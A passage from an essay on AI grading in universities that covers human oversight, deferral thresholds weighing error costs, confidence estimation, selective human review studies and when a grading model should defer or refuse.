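The usual reply is that an academic checks and approves the model's mark, which makes it the academic's judgment. Wonkhe objects that people tend to accept a number already in front of them. The university saves little time if the academic reads the essay closely enough to form an independent view. A less careful check saves time, but the university may then lose the protection given to academic judgment.

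The argument is plausible but untested, and its practical effect could be modest, because a student who won such a complaint would probably have the essay re-marked by a person, with no guarantee of a higher mark. The argument also applies mainly where the model marks first. If an academic marks the essay before seeing the model's mark, as in parallel marking, the university has an expert judgment to defend. Any university that uses AI should record who read each essay and when they saw the model's mark, because a later dispute may depend on those facts.

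### What students and staff want

OPRAISE held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from the three universities in its study. Both groups saw assessment as part of a "social contract" in which students make an effort and academics take their work seriously. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One feared that getting poor feedback from AI after working hard on an essay would feel as if the work had not reached "anyone of importance".

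Participants accepted differences between human markers, and some welcomed them, but they were less tolerant of differences between a human's mark and a machine's. Some distrust had little to do with accuracy. Staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs, and OPRAISE warns that a university may struggle to return to human marking once it has moved the staff and money elsewhere. Some participants thought that people would have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". Choosing the name for that reason would be a poor substitute for telling students plainly what the tool is.

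Twenty-five people can't represent students and staff in general, and the groups may have idealised human marking. When the feedback was the same length, participants struggled to tell whether a person or a model had written it. Many universities also mark exams anonymously, so the marker often can't take the personal relationship into account.

The first argument for using AI to grade is teachers' workload. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) considers a class of 50 students who each write a 1,500-word essay. A teacher who reads each essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on it reads and writes 85,000 words in total. Copeland still advises caution, because students come to university partly for their teachers' expertise and lose some of it if a model drafts the comments with little input from the teacher.

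Supporters reply that the time saved could go into things students value more, and OPRAISE mentions small-group teaching, individual mentoring and oral exams. Its human markers wrote 100 to 200 words of feedback per essay, and the models wrote three to eight times as much, though not every student wanted more. In Estonia's national exam, students get only a single number because marking by hand leaves little room for detailed feedback. A model could give each student a profile of strengths and weaknesses soon after the exam. Karjus and colleagues also cite the disagreements and successful appeals under the present system as a reason to let machines help. Human marking, too, falls short of the fairness students are owed under the social contract when a mark depends on which examiner reads the essay.

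These arguments support AI feedback on drafts and practice work more strongly than they support AI marks that count. A teacher may have no time to comment on a draft, and a student who gets a bad comment can ignore it. The AI Act also leaves most such feedback outside the high-risk category. But students in the focus groups valued the feeling that somebody had read their work, and they got it partly from comments. A university that leaves all feedback to a model could take that feeling away while complying with the law.

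## When should a model defer or refuse to grade?

The law often requires human involvement in marks that count, but leaves institutions to decide which submissions a person should read closely. A model should defer, or pass a case to a human grader, when the expected harm from a wrong mark exceeds the cost of human marking. It should refuse to grade when nobody could catch or correct its mistakes. Both decisions depend on how likely the mark is to be wrong, and the usual estimates of that likelihood miss many of the errors a model makes consistently.

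A provisional grade counts only after a person confirms it. For example, a model gives a history essay 62, and the student sees the mark once the teacher approves it. When a model defers, a person does the grading. A model that can't read half of a handwritten answer might send it to the teacher, with or without a provisional grade for the legible part. When a model refuses, it gives no grade and says so. If an employer asks it to score applicants' honesty from their cover letters, it should decline, because a letter doesn't show how honest its writer is.

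### Weighing errors against human time

Let p be the chance that the model's result is wrong, C the cost of a wrong result, and H the cost of having a person mark the work. Accepting the model's mark costs p × C on average, and deferring costs H. The grader should therefore defer when:

p × C > H, or p > H / C

If human marking costs 5 and a wrong result costs 40, the grader should defer when its chance of error is above 5 / 40 = 12.5%. Accepting its mark costs 4 on average when the chance of error is 10%, which is less than human marking, but 8 when the chance is 20%.

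This assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong with probability q, deferral still leaves an expected cost of q × C, and the threshold rises to q + H / C. With a human error rate of 10%, the grader should defer only when its own probability of error is above 22.5%.

Whether a marking error produces a wrong result depends on how the institution uses the mark. If only the degree class matters, a two-mark error is harmless for a student with 65 but may be serious for one with 69. The next table assumes a band from 60 to 69 and an unbiased grader whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 marks.

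| Model's mark | Chance that the work belongs in another band | Decision with a 12.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10% | Accept |
| 66 | 11% | Accept |
| 67 | 17% | Defer |
| 69 | 37% | Defer |

The models in the British psychology study were less accurate than this. Even at Cambridge, where they did best, they put 37% of the assignments in a different band from the human marker. Unless the university could tell which assignments those were, it would have to send every assignment to a person.

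A small bias can also matter near a grade boundary. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between model and human totals on handwritten university exams, but the model's totals were 0.68 marks too high on average. This would make no difference to most students, but a student who should have failed by half a mark could pass. In that study's procedure, a person reviews every grade before it becomes official.

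The harm from a wrong result also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose human marking still counts as a loss of 5. If an error on a practice essay counts as a loss of 10, the grader should defer only when the chance of error is above 50%. If an error that denies a student a university place counts as a loss of 400, the threshold falls to 1.25%. No current method can show that a model's mark for a single essay has so low a chance of error, so a person should mark all such essays. A right of appeal reduces the harm from an error, but only for students who use it.

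### Estimating the chance of error

One way to estimate the chance of error is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to have it grade the same answer several times and count how often it gives the same result. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can use the probability it assigned to its verdict. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods by having seven open models judge whether science answers met a rubric item.

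Stated confidence came closest to actual accuracy, off by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for five repeated gradings and 24 for the internal probability. But confidence is useful for choosing which answers to defer only if it is higher when the verdict is right. A grader that reports 75% confidence in every verdict and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for this purpose. With GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, comparing a right verdict with a wrong one showed higher stated confidence for the right one about two-thirds of the time, where guessing would give half.

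A model's confidence is too weak a signal to automate much grading. Even in the best runs, a school that wanted an error rate of 5% could accept only 11% to 20% of the verdicts. Confidence values also clustered near the top of the scale. Of the stated confidence and internal probability values combined, 86% were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would send almost nothing to a person. A school has to set its threshold by checking the model's confidence against human marks.

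### Repeated grading and selective review

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) describe the SURE system in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. They used the work of 46 students on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam, who answered 130 questions in five assignments. Three small models, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, each graded every answer 20 times on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The most frequent score became the grade, and the percentage of the 20 gradings that gave that score was the measure of certainty.

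The researchers used the first assignment to choose a threshold of 70% and then tested it on the other four. Below the threshold, a human score replaced the model's. The table shows the range of results over those four assignments. Deviations are in points on the Dutch ten-point scale, measured from the nearest end of the human range.

| Method | Grades within the human range | Largest deviation | Human time saved |
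|---|---|---|---|
| Three models combined, no review | 26–56% | 3.2 | All |
| gpt-oss-20b with selective review | 52–80% | 1.4 | 78–87% |
| Three models combined, with selective review | 85–91% | 0.4 | 26–58% |

Combining the models worked best because they often disagreed on the answers that one of them got wrong. But more disagreement meant more work for people, and on one assignment the system saved only about a quarter of their time.

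The researchers simulated the review. Four of them had already marked the answers, and the computer filled in one of their scores at random. Their marks also defined the correct score and the human range, so a teacher from outside the group would probably have agreed with those marks less.

In a further test, the much larger GPT-5 graded each answer seven times. Without any review, 78% of its course grades fell within the human range. Human review raised this to 87% and still saved about 93% of the marking time. GPT-5 repeated its scores consistently whether or not they matched the human ones, so the system had little to flag. Korthals and colleagues' suggestion that such models might remove the need for human oversight is therefore premature. Combining GPT-5 with two weaker models raised the share of grades within the human range to 96%, but people then had to do about 60% of the marking.

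Korthals and colleagues chose their threshold with the F1 score, which counts a missed error and an unnecessary review as equally bad. Under the earlier weights of 5 for a review and 40 for a missed error, an unnecessary review adds 5 to the total harm, while a missed error adds 35 more than a review would have. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that used Youden's index, which gives equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of correct marks left alone. Neither measure accounts for how much an error harms the student. A school should choose the threshold using its own weights for missed errors and reviews, which will usually mean more review.

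*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts a model's confidence to match its actual accuracy. It then grades 35% to 65% of short answers with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.80, sends the rest to teachers, and learns from their corrections.

### Consistent mistakes

Grading the same work repeatedly reveals random error but not systematic error. Suppose a grader always marks an essay 3 marks too low because it is written in dialect, and its marks also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 20 gradings reduces the random error to about 0.2 marks but leaves the 3-mark error unchanged. The grader looks certain because all 20 marks are close together.

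In the Amsterdam course, for example, one rubric originally took off a point if a student didn't explicitly mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote some version of "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the answers to that question got the wrong score. After the researchers reworded the rubric, the share was 14%, although they were also using other models by then. Asking GPT-4o to grade again with the old wording would mostly have given the same wrong scores.

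Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' results show that models often make confident mistakes. All five gradings of an answer agreed 89.5% of the time, yet the models were right on only about three-quarters of the answers. Even if every split vote was wrong, about a sixth of the unanimous verdicts must have been wrong.

A second model won't reveal mistakes that both models make, and the models in the British psychology study often made the same mistakes. People therefore also need to mark a random sample of the answers the grader seemed certain about.

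### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose the confidence threshold that guarantees a limit on errors when a model picks the better of two texts. People first judge a few hundred pairs. The model then judges the same pairs, and each of its judgments gets a confidence score. The software starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the model disagrees with people on pairs that score above it, and uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step, recalculating the limit each time, and keeps the last threshold before the limit exceeds the target.

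Suppose, as an invented example, that a school accepts at most 10% disagreement between the model and people. The model has a confidence of at least 0.90 on 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The school can be 90% sure that the true rate is below about 9%, so a threshold of 0.90 is acceptable. At a threshold of 0.85, 260 pairs qualify and the model disagrees with people on 22 of them, or 8.5%. The upper limit is now about 11%, so the school keeps the threshold at 0.90.

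Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries with a target of 90% agreement. It accepted verdicts on 56% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as designed. Accepting every verdict that GPT-4 gave at least 90% probability covered 90% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42% of the splits. To save money, the researchers had a cheap model judge each pair first and used a stronger one only when the cheap model's confidence was too low.

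One study measured confidence by giving the model examples of several people's past judgments, having it imitate each person, and checking how far the imitations agreed. In the same study, GPT-4's stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. But stated confidence had been the best calibrated of three methods on science answers, so a school has to test a confidence measure on its own kind of work.

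The guarantee has limits. It covers agreement with people, so any bias in their judgments carries over. It is also an average over all accepted cases. If a grader accepts 1,000 essays and gets 5% wrong, 30 of the 50 errors could fall on 100 dialect speakers, whose error rate would then be 30%. And the guarantee holds only if new submissions resemble those that people judged. It still held when Jung and colleagues switched to answers from different chatbots, but a new exam question could be a bigger change. The main tests also used 500 human judgments to set the threshold, more than a teacher with 50 essays could supply.

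Later work extends the method without removing these limits. *SCOPE* (2026) shows each pair to the model in both orders, so that position bias counts as uncertainty. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several models and can pass unclear pairs to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases a second time before abstaining, which lets the model decide more cases at the same error rate. Its conclusion leaves graded scales and subjective tasks, both of which are part of essay marking, to future research.

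### Does human review work?

Deferral helps only if the person gives a better mark than the model would have. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, and the teacher then gave their own mark.

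When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, who they thought had given it made no detectable difference. Teachers may therefore be more likely to miss an error that hurts a student when a machine makes it.

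However, the label is the smaller part of the problem. About half of the three-point error remained even when teachers thought the mark was a colleague's, although they could have worked out the right mark by counting the correct answers. The experiment had no group that saw the exercise without a mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining error comes from seeing the 5. It was also a survey with invented cases, and teachers may take more care with their own students.

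*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most participants overseeing an AI grader began by marking every test themselves and comparing the results. This protects students but saves no time. Others looked first at zeros, full marks, unusual answers, and cases where the AI's mark would fail a student. This is a sensible use of limited time because it directs attention to cases where an error is likely or harmful.

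Evidence from other professions suggests that combining a person's judgment with a model's is hard to do well. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

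Seeing a model's answer can help people when the answer is usually right. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports that teachers classified exam questions more accurately with suggestions from a model that was 95% accurate. But a model that defers well sends people the cases where it is most likely to be wrong, so its marks are least useful to them in those cases.

A person should therefore mark a deferred submission before seeing the model's mark. This takes no longer than the deferral rule assumes, since H already covers marking the work properly. It also makes agreement between the two marks stronger evidence that they are right. According to *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, two examiners agree more when the second has seen the first one's marks. The second may be making good use of the first examiner's notes, or may just be following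 the marks. The same precaution applies if the second marker is a model, because models also give marks closer to earlier scores they have seen.

If the two marks are far apart, a second person should read the work, also without seeing the earlier marks. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) cites a study in which adding a second examiner improved reliability the most, and adding a third or fourth improved it less.

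A warning about possible errors can help people who check a model's mark after seeing it. In the classification task described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received information about possible errors said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than correcting a particular one, so a warning is a poor substitute for having people mark the work without seeing the model's mark.

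### When is refusal right?

A grader should refuse when deferral can't protect the student, for example when nobody can appeal or reverse a serious decision. Suppose a foundation wants a model to reject scholarship applicants with no review or appeal. The model should decline to make the final decision. It could still summarise the applications against the published criteria, or give provisional scores if the foundation agrees to have people read the applications.

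A model should also refuse to grade when the mark counts and no competent person is available to oversee the grading. If a school asks for final marks on essays in a language that none of its teachers reads, nobody there can take over a difficult case or notice a nonsensical mark. The school could find an outside examiner. The model can still give feedback on practice essays without an examiner, as long as it tells the student that nobody has checked the feedback.

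A third reason to refuse is that nobody has tested the grader for the intended use. Corsi and colleagues show that a model's agreement with human marks at one university doesn't carry over to another. A grader that works well on 200-word school essays has no known error rate on master's theses, so the school has no value of p to put into the deferral rule. The grader should refuse to give marks that count, but it should still mark a trial set so that people can test it on the new work by comparing its marks with their own.

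A refusal should be as narrow as possible. If a model can't judge a drawing in a biology exam, it can still mark the written answers. It should explain which part it hasn't graded, why, and who could grade it. The software also needs a way to record that there is no grade. If it accepts only numbers, it might record the refusal as a zero.

### Objections

A model that refuses or defers may pass the work to a less accurate grader. Dickens, in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*, reports an Ofqual study in which nearly half of English Literature pupils didn't receive the grade that a senior examiner's marks would have given them on a particular paper. If a model is wrong 15% of the time and the available teacher is wrong 20% of the time, deferring to the teacher costs money and produces more errors.

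The objection is correct when the institution has measured the model's and the teacher's error rates against a standard that favours neither, and the deferral rule already accounts for it through q. But an institution shouldn't assume that a model is better just because people are unreliable. Even a model with a lower error rate than the teacher may be biased against some kinds of writing. A school might then accept the model's marks in general but defer to a teacher on the kinds of work where matched-pair tests have found a bias.

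People are also slower, and late results can lose a student a job or a place, so H should include the harm from delay. If a model defers more cases than teachers can read, the teachers will rush and q will rise. A school with a fixed number of teacher hours should spend them first on the cases where human marking prevents the most expected harm per minute. Students doing practice work often have no other source of feedback, so a refusal would leave them worse off.

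Another objection is that a model often can't know the stakes. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks for a mark may want a quick second opinion or the student's final grade. The model can't calculate C from the essay, and if it asks the user, the user can give a false answer. A school that runs its own software should therefore set the threshold for each exam and enforce review outside the model, so that no mark reaches a student's record without the required approval.

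A model in a public chatbot has less information about how its grade will be used. It can give a provisional grade, explain how uncertain the grade is, and ask whether it will count. If it will, the model should recommend that a person mark the work before reading the model's grade in detail, or have a colleague who hasn't seen the grade mark it. Grading every request as if nothing depended on it would be careless, but refusing every request that might be serious would deprive students of help with practice essays, and the user could try another chatbot.
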